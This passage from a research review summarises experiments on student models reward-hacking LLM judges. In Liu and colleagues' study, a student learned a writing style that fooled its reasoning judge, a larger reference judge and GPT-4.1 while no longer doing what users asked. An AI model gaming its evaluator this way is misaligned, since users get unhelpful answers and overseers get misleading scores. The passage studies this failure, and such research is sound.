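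Only one judge was smaller than its student, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters judging the 1.5-billion-parameter student. It was no easier to fool than the Qwen2.5 judge of the student's size, and if anything harder, since the student took 30 steps to fool it halfway, compared with 21 for the Qwen2.5 judge. But the smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the student, and judged slightly better than the larger judge. It also came from a newer model family and used a different prompt format. Wang's experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge much less capable than its student, the case Kenton and colleagues worry about most.

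### Judges that reason before giving a score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether letting a judge reason improves it, using general requests that have no answer key. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, whose scores the researchers treated as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give responses the same scores. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained student models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges.

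Every student trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. The student's scores from that judge rose to nearly the maximum, while its scores from the reference judge eventually fell. With a larger judge, the reference judge's scores peaked later and higher but still fell. With reasoning judges, they kept rising.

How well a judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test didn't predict the outcome. The table measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

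| Judge | Agreement on a fixed test | Students' final scores from the reference judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, but without imitating the reference judge's | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

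The high scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the responses of a Llama student trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned a way of writing that misled the judge, and all of the more than 100 responses they checked used it. This way of writing also misled the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against it. It misled GPT-4.1 as well, which preferred the student's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

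The student had therefore learned from the reasoning judges how to hack a much larger model it had never trained against. Plausibly, the small judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so whatever fooled a small judge also fooled the large one. In Zhou's experiment, an answer key exposed the same kind of failure immediately. Here the scores alone would have looked like a great success, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading what the student wrote.
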